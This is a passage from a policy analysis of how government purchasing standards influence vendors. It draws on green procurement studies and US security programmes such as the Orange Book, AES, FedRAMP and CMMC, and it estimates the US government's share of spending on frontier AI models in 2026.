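Public demand might instead have lowered prices, either by letting existing suppliers work at a larger scale or by bringing in competitors. The effect should then have been largest in small markets, where suppliers had little work and few competitors. In five of six tests, market size made no significant difference to the growth in accredited professionals, and in the sixth the effect was larger in bigger markets.

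Simcoe and Toffel favour a third explanation, a coordination problem. Developers hesitate to plan a LEED building if few local architects and contractors know the standard, and those professionals hesitate to learn it if few developers ask for it. A city that commits to LEED for its own buildings guarantees some work, so professionals get accredited to do it, and private developers can then hire them.

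This explanation requires developers and accredited professionals to respond to each other, which is hard to establish because a fashion for green building would increase both private registrations and accreditations. To isolate the effect of professionals on developers, Simcoe and Toffel used policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away, assuming these policies affect local developers only by increasing the number of accredited professionals in the region. To isolate the effect of developers on professionals, they used differences in how much each city was building. Both effects were positive, and each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

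The first assumption may not hold, because a regional change in attitudes could influence both distant city councils and local developers. Simcoe and Toffel control for some measures of green tastes, but can't rule this out completely. They also note that a coordination problem requires two positive effects, but that finding both doesn't prove there was one.

Their estimates suggest the feedback was modest. A 10% increase in nearby professionals raised private registrations by about 1%, and a 10% increase in registrations raised the number of professionals by about 12%. An initial 10% increase in professionals would therefore lead to a further increase of only about 1.2%. The two estimates cover somewhat different areas, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that a small initial increase would not start self-sustaining growth.

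Simcoe and Toffel cite a similar example from Kenneth Corts (2010), who studied government purchases of cars that run on either petrol or ethanol. The purchases led local filling stations to supply more ethanol, which private drivers could then buy too.

The cities influenced private developers by increasing the supply of something both needed. This coordination mechanism works even when vendors can sell different products to different customers. Each building is a separate product, so a contractor can build a LEED city hall next to a conventional office block. The threshold formula leaves this mechanism out because it treats other customers' response to a compliant product as fixed.

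For AI, the shared input might be independent auditors. Few people will train to audit AI models unless someone will hire them, and a buyer can't require an audit that nobody can perform. A government that promised steady demand for audits could make them easier for private companies to obtain, even if AI vendors made a separate version of their models for the government. A standard that requires only a document the vendor can write itself would not have this effect.

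A government that solves a coordination problem also helps choose the standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn that public buyers could lock a market into a poor standard, especially if the firms that wrote it were trying to head off stricter regulation. They could not tell whether city policies had locked the market into LEED or whether everyone had simply settled on the most popular option.

### How large the government's share was

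Federal, state and local governments together accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, according to Marron's *Greener Public Purchasing as an Environmental Policy Instrument* (2004), which Simcoe and Toffel cite. Of the other industries Marron compared, only munitions had a higher government share, so governments bought about a quarter or less in the rest.

The 26% figure is a poor estimate of the market share behind the Californian results. It covers maintenance and repair across the country, while most of the cities' policies applied to new buildings. It also combines three levels of government, and each policy bound only one city. Local governments accounted for about 11% of LEED registrations in the matched sample, but that share was partly a result of the policies, and it doesn't measure how much of the whole building market the cities controlled.

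LEED was also attractive to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel cite studies that found rents 3–5% higher in LEED buildings, along with higher occupancy and sale prices. Extra design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project, plus whatever the developer spent on better materials. Many developers could therefore expect to gain from complying once they could find the right people, which lowers the market share a buyer needs to influence them.

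Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about applying their results where the government's share is small, compliance brings few direct benefits, or the standards and technology are already mature. AI standards are not mature, which supports the comparison. Whether the other two concerns apply depends on the market and the requirement.

### Changes inside firms that won green contracts

*The Greener, the Better?* (Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida, 2024) examines whether companies that sold to the US government changed their own conduct, a question on which the Californian study provides little evidence. A federal programme requires agencies that buy certain products to choose those with the highest practicable content of recovered material. It covers about $88 billion of purchases a year, roughly a sixth of the federal procurement budget.

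Chiappinelli and colleagues combined contract records with the emissions and accounts of publicly traded US firms from 2007 to 2019. They compared how firms changed after winning their first green contract with how other firms changed over the same period. The winners' emission intensity (greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of total assets) fell by about 5%, and their labour productivity rose by 10%. Improvements in emission intensity became statistically significant from the second year, while economic improvements took three to five years. Both lasted well beyond the contracts.

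Winners also spent more on research and development, which Chiappinelli and colleagues consider a key reason for the improvements. The winners' sales to non-government customers rose too, so there was no sign that green public sales had displaced private ones.

The study found no detectable fall in the firms' total emissions, although the trend was downward. The winning firms may have become cleaner for their size while growing. Their revenue and employment increased, but Chiappinelli and colleagues do not attribute this growth to the contracts because larger firms were more likely to win them. An AI vendor could likewise make fewer harmful errors per thousand uses and still cause as many in total because more people use its product.

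Before their first green contract, the winners had about the same emission intensity as other firms, so Chiappinelli and colleagues conclude that the programme did not select greener firms. Cleaner and dirtier firms both won contracts, and both improved afterwards. This suggests that the programme worked more by getting vendors to adapt than by shifting contracts to greener vendors.

The study may have missed some selection, however, because it compares firms by emissions, while the programme rewards recovered material. A firm that already used a lot of recycled steel might have had an advantage in the bidding without having unusually low emissions for its size.

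The effect of the green requirement is also hard to separate from the effect of winning a contract. Chiappinelli and colleagues cite studies from Austria, Brazil and South Korea in which firms that sold to the government had lasting increases in revenue and employment. A large, reliable customer gives a firm money to invest whether or not the contract has environmental conditions. The study also counts a purchase as green if the product is on the programme's list, which doesn't establish how much recycled material each item contained.

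The most useful result for judging a buyer's influence is that the effects were stronger for smaller firms, less innovative firms and those that relied most on green contracts for their revenue. Krieger and Zipperer (2022), whom Chiappinelli and colleagues cite, similarly found that green contracts in Germany led to environmental innovation mostly among small firms. These findings fit the idea that a vendor's response depends on how much of its business comes from the buyer.

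Small AI vendors may therefore change first. But the wider market would change little if the largest developers, which supply the underlying models, had too little at stake to follow.

### Weaker results in Sweden

Swedish authorities have used green criteria extensively, but with less effect. In 337 purchases of cleaning services in 2009 and 2010, they set an average of between four and five environmental criteria, for things such as chemicals, vehicles and eco-labelled products. The criteria had little overall effect on which firms bid or how many.

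This is probably because most of the criteria covered things that cleaning firms already did. If a requirement had been expensive to meet, some firms should have stayed away. Only the requirement for an environmental management system (a formal process for tracking and reducing a firm's environmental impact) consistently had this effect. It reduced the number of bids and made the authority more likely to disqualify a bid. Asking for eco-labelled products made firms more likely to bid, perhaps because it attracted those that already used them.

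The authorities announced plans to check compliance with their environmental criteria in only 10% of the purchases. Bids were more likely to qualify when authorities announced these checks, possibly because bidders took the criteria more seriously. OMB's list of minimum documents for LLM purchases could have a similarly weak effect.

In 2006, the Swedish government set a goal for 25% of publicly purchased food to be organic by 2010, although organic food cost more. The goal was partly meant to get farmers to convert their land. By 2019, organic products made up 39% of public food purchases, and 20.4% of farmland was organic. *Stimulating green production through the public procurement of final products* (Jörgensen, 2021) examined how much of the money reached Swedish farmers and how much land they converted.

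Public buyers accounted for 8% to 18% of organic food sales, depending on the year, but a much smaller share of all food sales. Jörgensen's figures for 2019 imply that they made about 3.5% of combined public and retail food purchases, and their share would be lower if restaurant meals were included.

Organic food cost about 32% more than conventional food in 2018. Swedish customers, public and private, paid roughly 5.3 billion kronor extra for it, but Swedish organic farmers received only about 1.1 billion of that. The rest went to foreign producers and to companies between the farm and the customer. A school may do a good deal for Swedish farmland by buying organic milk, but not by buying imports such as organic bananas or coffee.

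Jörgensen estimates that a 10% increase in organic food sales led to about 3% more organic farmland two years later. The response was stronger for food that depends mainly on Swedish farms, such as meat, dairy and grain products. Lindström also studied the 2006 policy in *How Green Public Procurement can drive conversion of farmland*, and Jörgensen reports that the county purchasing data in that study showed a 4% response.

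These estimates can't establish how much of the change came from public buyers. Public and private purchases rose almost in parallel, so Jörgensen could not separate their effects reliably, and his main calculations use only 14 yearly observations. Subsidies also encouraged farmers to switch to organic farming. He associates a change in the subsidy rules around 2009 with about 125,000 more hectares of certified organic land.

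The Swedish case also comes closest to showing crowding out. Farmers must wait two years before they can sell their produce as organic, and there were considerable shortages between 2013 and 2016. Jörgensen suggests that public purchases may temporarily take food away from private customers when demand grows faster than expected. AI testing could have the same problem if a standard took effect before there were enough testers.

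Pack sizes were another obstacle to spillovers into shops. Public kitchens buy food in different pack sizes from households, so producers could not simply sell the same packs in shops at a lower price. This creates a separate version for the public buyer, for reasons unrelated to organic farming. In AI, a government edition with its own hosting and security features could similarly keep an improvement from reaching ordinary customers, even if the vendor was not trying to avoid the standard.

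### What range of shares the cases support

Computers would be a closer comparison with AI than buildings or food. Simcoe and Toffel cite Renetta Siemens (2003), who suggested that the government encouraged innovation in electronics by preferring computers with the Energy Star label, which marks energy-efficient products. But without an estimate of the effect or of the government's share of the market, the case can't help locate a threshold.

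| Case | Buyer's share | Cost to other customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEED buildings in California | 26% of US maintenance and repair construction, all levels of government; about 11% of LEED registrations in the matched cities | Often a net gain, with rents 3–5% higher | 2.1 more private registrations a year for each year of the policy; not significant when following cities over time |
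| US products with recovered material | Share of the market unknown; a sixth of federal purchasing | Not measured; winners' private sales rose | Emission intensity down about 5%; no detectable fall in total emissions |
| Swedish cleaning services | Unknown | Probably little, as many firms already complied | Little effect on which firms bid |
| Swedish organic food | About 3.5% of food; 8–18% of organic food | About 32% more for those who chose organic | More organic farmland, but the public buyers' part is unclear |

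Where the buyer's market share is known, the positive results come from buyers with between about 3.5% and 26% of the market. The cases are therefore consistent with a threshold anywhere from a few percent to about a quarter of the market. The evidence for the lower end is weaker because it comes from Swedish organic farming, where private demand and subsidies could explain much of the growth.

The range applies only to requirements that other customers like or can ignore. Private developers could earn higher rents from LEED buildings, and Swedish shoppers could keep buying conventional milk. In none of the cases did a buyer's requirement make the main product worse for everyone else. When that happens, the calculated thresholds for AI vendors rise to 18% and above.

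The cases measure a government's share of different things (all construction, LEED registrations and organic food sales), so they can't be used to narrow the range to one number. None of them measures a government's share of a particular vendor's profit. Finding a threshold would also require comparing similar requirements from buyers of different sizes, including some that succeeded and some that failed because the buyer was too small. The clearest failure here, in Swedish cleaning, was probably due more to undemanding criteria than to the buyer's size.

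## What security procurement shows about market share

Security standards are a closer comparison with AI than standards for buildings or food. A vendor that makes a program more secure for one buyer can copy it for every other customer at almost no cost. Buyers also can't tell how secure a program is just by using it, and the same is largely true of a model's honesty or safety. The US government has set security conditions on the computers and software it buys since the 1980s, with mixed results.

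### High-security computers that few agencies bought

In the 1970s, the US military wanted computers that could hold secret files while people without the right clearance used the same machine. It first paid contractors to build prototypes. Late in the decade, the Defense Department switched to publishing criteria, evaluating commercial products against them and relying on computer makers to build what it needed. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) is a history of those criteria, which were nicknamed for the colour of their cover. Lipner reviewed drafts of them and later led the team behind Microsoft's secure development process.

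The Orange Book, published in 1983, sorted products into classes. Class C2 required features such as logins, audit records and controls that let users decide who could open their files. Class B1 added mandatory controls, which gave every file a label such as "Secret" and every user a clearance. The system compared the two to decide who had access, and the file's owner could not override it. Classes B2, B3 and A1 required increasingly strong evidence that the design was sound. Officials expected vendors to start at C2, learn mandatory controls at B1 and then build the high-security systems the military wanted most.

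Teams of evaluators from the government and its research centres checked the products, and the results soon surprised vendors. A draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF as an example of a C2 product, but RACF earned only C1 in 1984, apparently because it didn't guarantee that new files would be free of data left over from deleted ones. Evaluators also began to insist on design documents that the Orange Book barely required at the lower classes. Vendors hired people to write these documents, though their own developers had no use for them.

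By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year for lack of a market. IBM had already given its B2 version of the Xenix operating system to a consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

Lipner attributes the shortage mainly to limited demand, including from the government itself. Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and the controls did not suit some military work either. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a message system, the controls made the system almost unusable.

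The government then accepted a lower standard, C2. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Completed evaluations across all classes rose from four in 1991 to 17 in 1994, so much of the growth came after the deadline. Most vendors submitted their standard operating system instead of making a special one. As a result, almost every commercial operating system an agency could buy had gone through a C2 evaluation.

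The government's market share can't explain why the C2 requirement succeeded and the one for mandatory controls failed, because the buyer and many of the vendors were the same for both. Other customers could use C2 features or ignore them, so k, the share of profit from those customers that a vendor loses by complying, was close to zero. For mandatory controls k would have been high, so a vendor needed a separate high-security product, and agencies bought too few such products to pay for one. The 1987 policy also set its minimum at C2, so it gave agencies no reason to buy anything higher. Either difference could explain the result.

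Even at C2, where the required features are now common, Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. From the late 1990s, researchers looking for flaws in commercial software found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014, the officials running the American successor to the Orange Book scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

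Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how vendors built products, though he does not estimate its share of sales.

### Encryption that spread to everyone

Federal encryption standards reached many more private customers. The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets technical standards for federal agencies, and by 1993 its staff had decided that faster computers and better code-breaking were making DES vulnerable. NIST held a public competition for a replacement and published the winner as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

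Agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use an approved algorithm in a product that has passed testing under FIPS 140, a companion standard. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018), a study for NIST, treats two testing programmes as part of the AES programme. One tests whether a product carries out the algorithm correctly, and the other tests the module that contains the algorithm.

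AES now protects web traffic, Wi-Fi networks and phones. NIST estimates its economic impact at $250 billion, based on a survey of public and private users and of companies that build encryption into products, according to CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard*. Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, quotes a narrower estimate from the same research, which covers only the 169 survey respondents and puts benefits at $8.9 billion, against costs to NIST of $127 million. Both figures estimate the value of having the standard, but they don't separate the effect of federal purchases from the effect of NIST publishing a good algorithm that anyone could use for free.

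Private customers had strong reasons of their own to adopt AES. Two computers can exchange encrypted data only if both support the same algorithm, so each organization that adopts AES makes it more useful to the next. A similar coordination effect may have helped green building spread in California, but the effect was probably stronger for AES. AES was also free, and cryptographers had publicly tried to break it. Vendors had little reason to keep a weaker algorithm for their other customers.

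The standard is also easy to check, because a laboratory can run a program on inputs with known correct outputs and compare the results. Orange Book evaluators, by contrast, had to judge whether an entire operating system was secure, and they argued with vendors for years about what the criteria meant.

The government's algorithm has spread more widely than the configuration its laboratories tested, so ordinary customers who got the algorithm did not necessarily get the tested version. A FIPS 140 certificate covers particular versions of a cryptographic module, and a vendor that updates the module may have to get it tested again. Windows and several versions of Linux therefore have a "FIPS mode" that restricts them to approved cryptography, and most private customers can leave it off.

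### Cloud services with and without a government edition

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements that cloud services must meet before they can hold government information. A private auditor examines each service and reports to both the provider and the government, which decides whether to authorize the service. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Schoemaker (2024) considers this a successful use of outside auditors.

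FedRAMP authorizes a particular cloud offering, so a provider can submit its main service or build a separate one. Amazon opened GovCloud, an isolated set of data centres for government work, in 2011, shortly before the government launched FedRAMP. In 2013, it got both GovCloud and its ordinary US data centres authorized. GovCloud later met FedRAMP's highest level of requirements, while Amazon's ordinary US service stayed at the moderate level. Google got its ordinary cloud service authorized at the highest level.

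The same standard can lead one vendor to upgrade its main product and another to make a separate version. Amazon built GovCloud partly for customers whose data fell under export controls, so it had already paid much of the cost of a separate version when FedRAMP arrived. A vendor that already has a government edition will find it cheaper to add the next requirement there, even if that requirement alone would not have justified a separate version.

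FedRAMP's effect on ordinary customers is harder to judge. Some now use services that meet a federal standard, but large cloud providers may already have had most of the required controls.

### Defence contractors that graded themselves

The Defense Department's share of sales varies widely among its suppliers. A missile-parts maker may have almost no other customers, while a large software company might lose its defence sales with little effect. The department has struggled for nearly a decade to impose a standard even on the specialized firms, which suggests that a large share of a supplier's sales isn't enough to make this easy.

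Since 2017, suppliers that handle "controlled unclassified information" (sensitive government information that is not classified) have had to meet security requirements that NIST wrote. There are 110 requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

For years, the department mostly let suppliers report their own compliance. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found many of the controls missing, including some of the most basic. Schoemaker cites a 2022 survey of 300 suppliers in which 70% said they complied but only 13% met the minimum. An inspector general's review of ten research contractors that year found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies.

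Self-attestation that no one checks can favor vendors that don't comply, because they can underbid suppliers that pay for the required controls. The government can sue over false statements, but usually long after the vendor has won the work. TrustedSec's *CMMC Is Not Cancelled* lists several settlements. Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 in a case that included a false compliance score for a fictitious computer environment. Logzone paid $507,144 in 2026 after government assessors scored it −170 on a scale from −203 to 110.

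The department's solution was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified in 2024. CMMC has three levels, based on the sensitivity of the information a supplier handles. At Level 2, most suppliers with controlled defence information would need an assessment by an approved private organization every three years. The department accepted self-assessments during the first phase, which began in November 2025. The second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts.

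By February 2026, 896 suppliers had final Level 2 certificates and another 110 assessments were under way, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*. That is about 1% of the roughly 78,000 suppliers that Schoemaker says the department planned to have audited, but the department had not planned for a high number this early. In *We Predicted 2026. Here's What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026), Summit 7, which sells compliance services, expected 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the department's schedule.

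On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second phase. It cited high costs, suppliers being driven away and too few assessors in its announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. Contracting officials also had to remove outside assessment requirements from solicitations already open. Under DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, issued for the suspension, the department returned to self-assessments and selected government checks.

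#### The dispute over cost and supplier exit

In a news release praising the suspension, the US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that compliance could cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. By those estimates, self-assessment saves only about a third. Most of the rest presumably goes on security and paperwork that the firm needs either way.

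The Defense Department estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor. CSIS explains that this estimate leaves out the security controls themselves, because suppliers should have had them since 2017. CMMC was therefore a moderately expensive inspection for firms that already had the controls, but firms that had only claimed to have them had to pay for the controls and the assessment at once.

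SBA also warned that more than 120,000 small firms would have to rely on "about 100 approved assessors". The 100 is probably a count of organizations, since GAO reported 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors at the end of 2025. Summit 7 disputes both of SBA's numbers and says there were enough qualified people in April 2026 for about 255 assessment teams. Its business depends on demand for certification, but GAO's figures support its distinction between organizations and assessors. GAO was still worried about capacity and found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage.

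There is much less evidence on suppliers leaving. SBA says compliance pressures caused many firms "to leave or consider leaving" defence work, and the department says the suspension kept companies from being forced out. Neither gives a count, so it is impossible to tell whether CMMC was driving out careless firms, as a security standard should, or good suppliers that couldn't afford the paperwork.

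CSIS notes that a company seeking its first defence contract might have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it could compete, which would favour existing suppliers. Main contractors also demanded CMMC Level 2 from small subcontractors that had no access to controlled information, in case they needed it later, so a standard can spread well beyond the firms it was meant for.

#### A buyer that gave way

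GAO had warned in March 2026 that the department could undermine the programme's purpose if it issued many waivers to deal with problems. The suspension in effect gave every supplier a waiver. In the race calculation, the department turned out to be a buyer that would buy whether or not suppliers were certified. Suppliers that got certified early had paid for an assessment that their competitors could now put off.

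The department may still bring back a version of CMMC. More than half of the over 1,100 responses to its request for comments supported the pause, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said she wanted to replace "point-in-time assessments" with something more continuous. By late October, her task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026).

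CMMC was unlikely to help a supplier's other customers much because it covers the supplier's own computers, not the products it sells. CSIS notes that a supplier can comply by setting up a separate environment for the controlled information. The rest of its network can then remain unchanged.

### The software form that OMB withdrew

The government's attempt to set a security standard for all the software it buys was less demanding than CMMC and ended early. After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, OMB told agencies in September 2022 to collect a self-attestation from software producers. In March 2024, the White House approved a common form on which producers stated that they followed certain secure development practices from a longer NIST list.

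OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 through memorandum M-26-05. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance to ask for, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. The standard had already become less permanent because the Trump administration had dropped a plan to write the process into the government's main procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

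According to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*, OMB director Russell Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and said it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs.

Lipner disagrees about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, writing that any organization with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements. Lipner, the historian of the Orange Book, is also executive director of SAFECode, a software industry association. Vendors only had to state that they followed the practices, without producing a document to prove it.

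But if good vendors could sign the form without changing anything and nobody routinely checked the others, it did little to distinguish between them. It might have led some less careful vendors to improve before signing, though the experience with defence suppliers suggests that others would have signed without improving.

Lipner's stronger argument is that the form gave every vendor a consistent message from the whole government. If each agency writes its own requirements, vendors must analyse them all and prepare separate paperwork, which leaves less time to improve the software. Separate requirements also weaken the government's bargaining position. A vendor that earns 8% of its profit from the government as a whole may earn less than 1% from any one agency, so a requirement worth meeting for the whole government may not be worth meeting for a single agency.

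### Testing CSET's advice for AI

Schoemaker's report for CSET draws lessons from cybersecurity for AI procurement. Its premise is that NIST's cybersecurity framework has become a "de facto standard" worldwide because the government is a major customer, and that companies often extend federal requirements to their commercial business. The first claim relies on NIST's own summary of public comments about the framework. The cases only partly support the second, because C2 features and AES reached private customers but mandatory controls did not.

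He first recommends sorting AI systems by risk and setting requirements to match. A sorting arm on an assembly line, for example, should not face the same rules as a missile's targeting system. The cases support this but also suggest that classification is difficult. CMMC had levels, but main contractors still pushed Level 2 onto firms that didn't need it. Harper reports complaints that the department marked controlled information inconsistently, which leaves suppliers unsure what they have to protect.

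Schoemaker would also reserve audits for the riskiest systems because they are expensive. The Defense Department had already tried this when it redesigned CMMC, cutting the number of suppliers that needed an outside audit from about 221,000 to 78,000. The smaller programme was still too big to survive. Reducing the number of audits doesn't help a buyer if there are still far more than the available auditors can handle.

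AI could be easier to audit. Schoemaker points out that FedRAMP auditors assess one product at a time, while CMMC assessors examine a company's practices, and he expects AI audits to resemble FedRAMP's. An agency could also cover much of its AI use by auditing the few developers whose models its products run on, but it would lose that advantage if it required a separate audit of every contractor that uses AI. Developers also update their models often, and an audit of last year's model provides little information about its replacement.

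He wants private auditors to do the assessments and the government to make the final decision, as in FedRAMP. One objection to the first version of CMMC was that it let private assessors decide who could bid. But the Orange Book kept both the assessment and the decision within the government's own system and still ran into trouble, so who decides probably matters less than whether the criteria are clear and the buyer acts on the result.

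Schoemaker's advice to train procurement staff before a standard takes effect looks sound, but the department did not follow it. CMMC officials wanted about 113,000 staff to take an introductory course within a year of the programme's start in November 2025. GAO found that 267 had completed it by September of that year, although the voluntary course had been available since February.

Schoemaker's last recommendation is to use contracts to make vendors report AI incidents. The Defense Department already requires suppliers to report cyber incidents, and he says such terms have increased reporting, although he gives no figures. None of the cases here tests whether reports led to safer products.

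All five recommendations are about designing and running a standard. None covers a buyer that drops its standard because it needs the suppliers, which happened two years after the report came out.

### Why some standards lasted

| Standard | Government's share | Who checked | Did agencies insist on it? | Effect on ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, B2 and above | No figure, but too small to support the products | Government evaluators | Few bought the products | Almost none |
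| Orange Book, C2 | No figure; the same buyer | Government evaluators | Yes, for national security information | Features became common, perhaps anyway |
| AES and FIPS 140 | No figure | Testing laboratories | Yes, for sensitive data | Algorithm became nearly universal; tested versions did not |
| FedRAMP | No figure | Private auditors, with the government deciding | Yes, before a service holds government data | Some main services met it; some vendors used government editions |
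| CMMC | Very high for some suppliers, low for others | Mostly suppliers themselves | No, the department suspended outside assessment | Little, as it covers suppliers' networks |
| Software attestation | No figure | Nobody, routinely | For less than two years | Unknown |

The security cases can't narrow the range of market shares from the green procurement cases, because almost none of them includes a measured share. They do show that a large share isn't enough. The Defense Department had the most influence over its specialized suppliers, and it still gave up on checking them before the main deadline.

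The standards that had the most effect were those that agencies had to follow when buying. Making agencies follow a standard is hard because the people who write it are usually not the people who need the product. The security specialists who ran the Orange Book programme wanted high-security computers, but other officials did the buying and had other priorities. With CMMC, the department wanted secure suppliers but also wanted weapons quickly, and by 2026 it cared more about speed.

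A buyer can make its threat to refuse noncompliant products more believable by making sure compliant ones are available when the standard takes effect. By the mid-1990s, agencies could easily insist on C2 because most commercial operating systems had it. But as CMMC's deadline approached, perhaps a few thousand suppliers were certified, and refusing the rest would have disrupted the department's own programmes. An AI standard that depends on outside testing needs enough testers, and at least one compliant vendor for each important use, before the deadline.

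Enforcement mainly determines whether the buyer gets what it asked for, while adoption by other customers depends more on what they want. If the government had forced every agency to buy computers with mandatory controls, vendors would probably have built more of them, but companies would have kept buying ordinary ones. AES spread because private users wanted encryption too, and because a laboratory could check that a product had it.

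## Measuring the US government's share of the AI market

In the threshold formula, g is the share of a vendor's profit that comes from the buyer. Estimating g for the US government requires a definition of the market, the vendors' revenue and a record of agency spending.

The narrowest useful market is access to frontier models, the most capable ones, which customers buy by subscription or by the token (a small unit of text). AI applications are a broader market, which includes contractors that build systems around a model. A still broader market includes the cloud services that offer models, and the chips and data centres behind them. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) cites a projection of $2.52 trillion for all AI spending worldwide in 2026, of which US federal contracts would be about 0.1%.

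The right market to measure depends on who would have to comply with a purchasing standard. Developers would have to comply with a rule about how models behave, so the rest of this section mostly measures the market for access to frontier models. But a rule about data storage would apply to cloud providers, which may have much more federal business to lose. Microsoft's agreement with GSA covers office software and cloud services as well as its Copilot assistant, and GSA said it could save agencies $3.1 billion in the first year, according to Quartz's *Microsoft joins Google in offering billions in cloud discounts*. Saving that much would require purchases worth even more at list price.

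### What the vendors earn

Anthropic's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion in early October, or $70 billion if counted the same way as Anthropic's.

Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. The numerator and denominator of g have to count these sales the same way. If agencies spent $500 million on OpenAI's models through cloud providers, that would be 0.7% of $70 billion, but dividing it by $50 billion would give 1%.

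If both companies' revenue is counted the way Anthropic counts its own, their combined annualized revenue is about $151 billion, so each $1 billion of federal spending is about 0.7% of the total. This total excludes Google, which offers the government Gemini combined with cloud services, so the government's share of the whole frontier market is smaller.

The government's share also shrinks quickly if federal spending stays flat while the market grows. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year, when $1 billion of federal spending would have been more than 3% of it. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, put their revenue at $100 billion by July, when the same spending would have been 1%. Growth may not continue at this rate.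 Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes that Anthropic, in its own filing, warns of a slowdown.

### What agencies pay directly

Denford and colleagues searched federal contracts for descriptions that mention AI and found 1,743 that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had obligated, or formally committed, $7.2 billion to these contracts, about $2.8 billion a year. The contracts could eventually be worth up to $91.8 billion, though agencies may never reach that maximum. A few large awards account for much of it. Host (2025) reports in *5 Biggest Defense AI Contracts in FY 2025* that the ten largest defence AI awards of that year had a combined value of $38.3 billion.

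Keyword counts depend heavily on the method. GovWin IQ's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) found $5.6 billion in AI obligations over three fiscal years. Denford and colleagues had found only $675 million for January 2022 to September 2023, which covers 21 of those 36 months. A search for "AI" also misses AI that vendors add to software under existing contracts, one of the main ways of acquiring AI that GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) describes.

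If all $2.8 billion a year went to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would be 1.9% of their revenue. Most of the money probably goes to other companies. Denford and colleagues name Booz Allen Hamilton, Palantir and Accenture among the large contractors that had entered this market by 2024. These companies mainly sell services and applications.

Anthropic's latest agreement with GSA allows a more direct estimate. It gives federal, state and local governments a 40% discount, which should save them $1 billion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). That implies they would pay $1.5 billion. The discount runs until January 2029, so if the estimate covers the whole period, governments would pay about $0.7 billion a year. That is 0.8% of Anthropic's current revenue, and the federal government's share is smaller.

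Governments probably account for an even smaller share of profit than of revenue. Suppose Anthropic spends $50 to serve usage that it sells to a private customer for $100. A government customer pays $60 for the same usage, so Anthropic makes $10 instead of $50. Governments would then provide 0.8% of its revenue but only about 0.3% of its profit. On the same assumption, OpenAI, which gives agencies 50% off, would make no profit from them.

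The $50 is a guess, and large private customers may have discounts too. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. That margin can't replace the guess because it also subtracts research and other costs that Anthropic would pay whether or not it met the government's standard.

The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion in potential contract value, which leaves about $1.1 billion for every other agency. OMB's December 2025 memorandum exempts national security systems, so it may not apply to much of the department's AI budget.

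### Counting users

Counting users can capture adoption that the government barely pays for. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that GSA's AI agreements had given about 3.4 million people in government access to AI tools by May 2026, and that OpenAI said it had over 1 million users in federal, state and local government. Hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), so the government's share is probably below 1% by this measure too.

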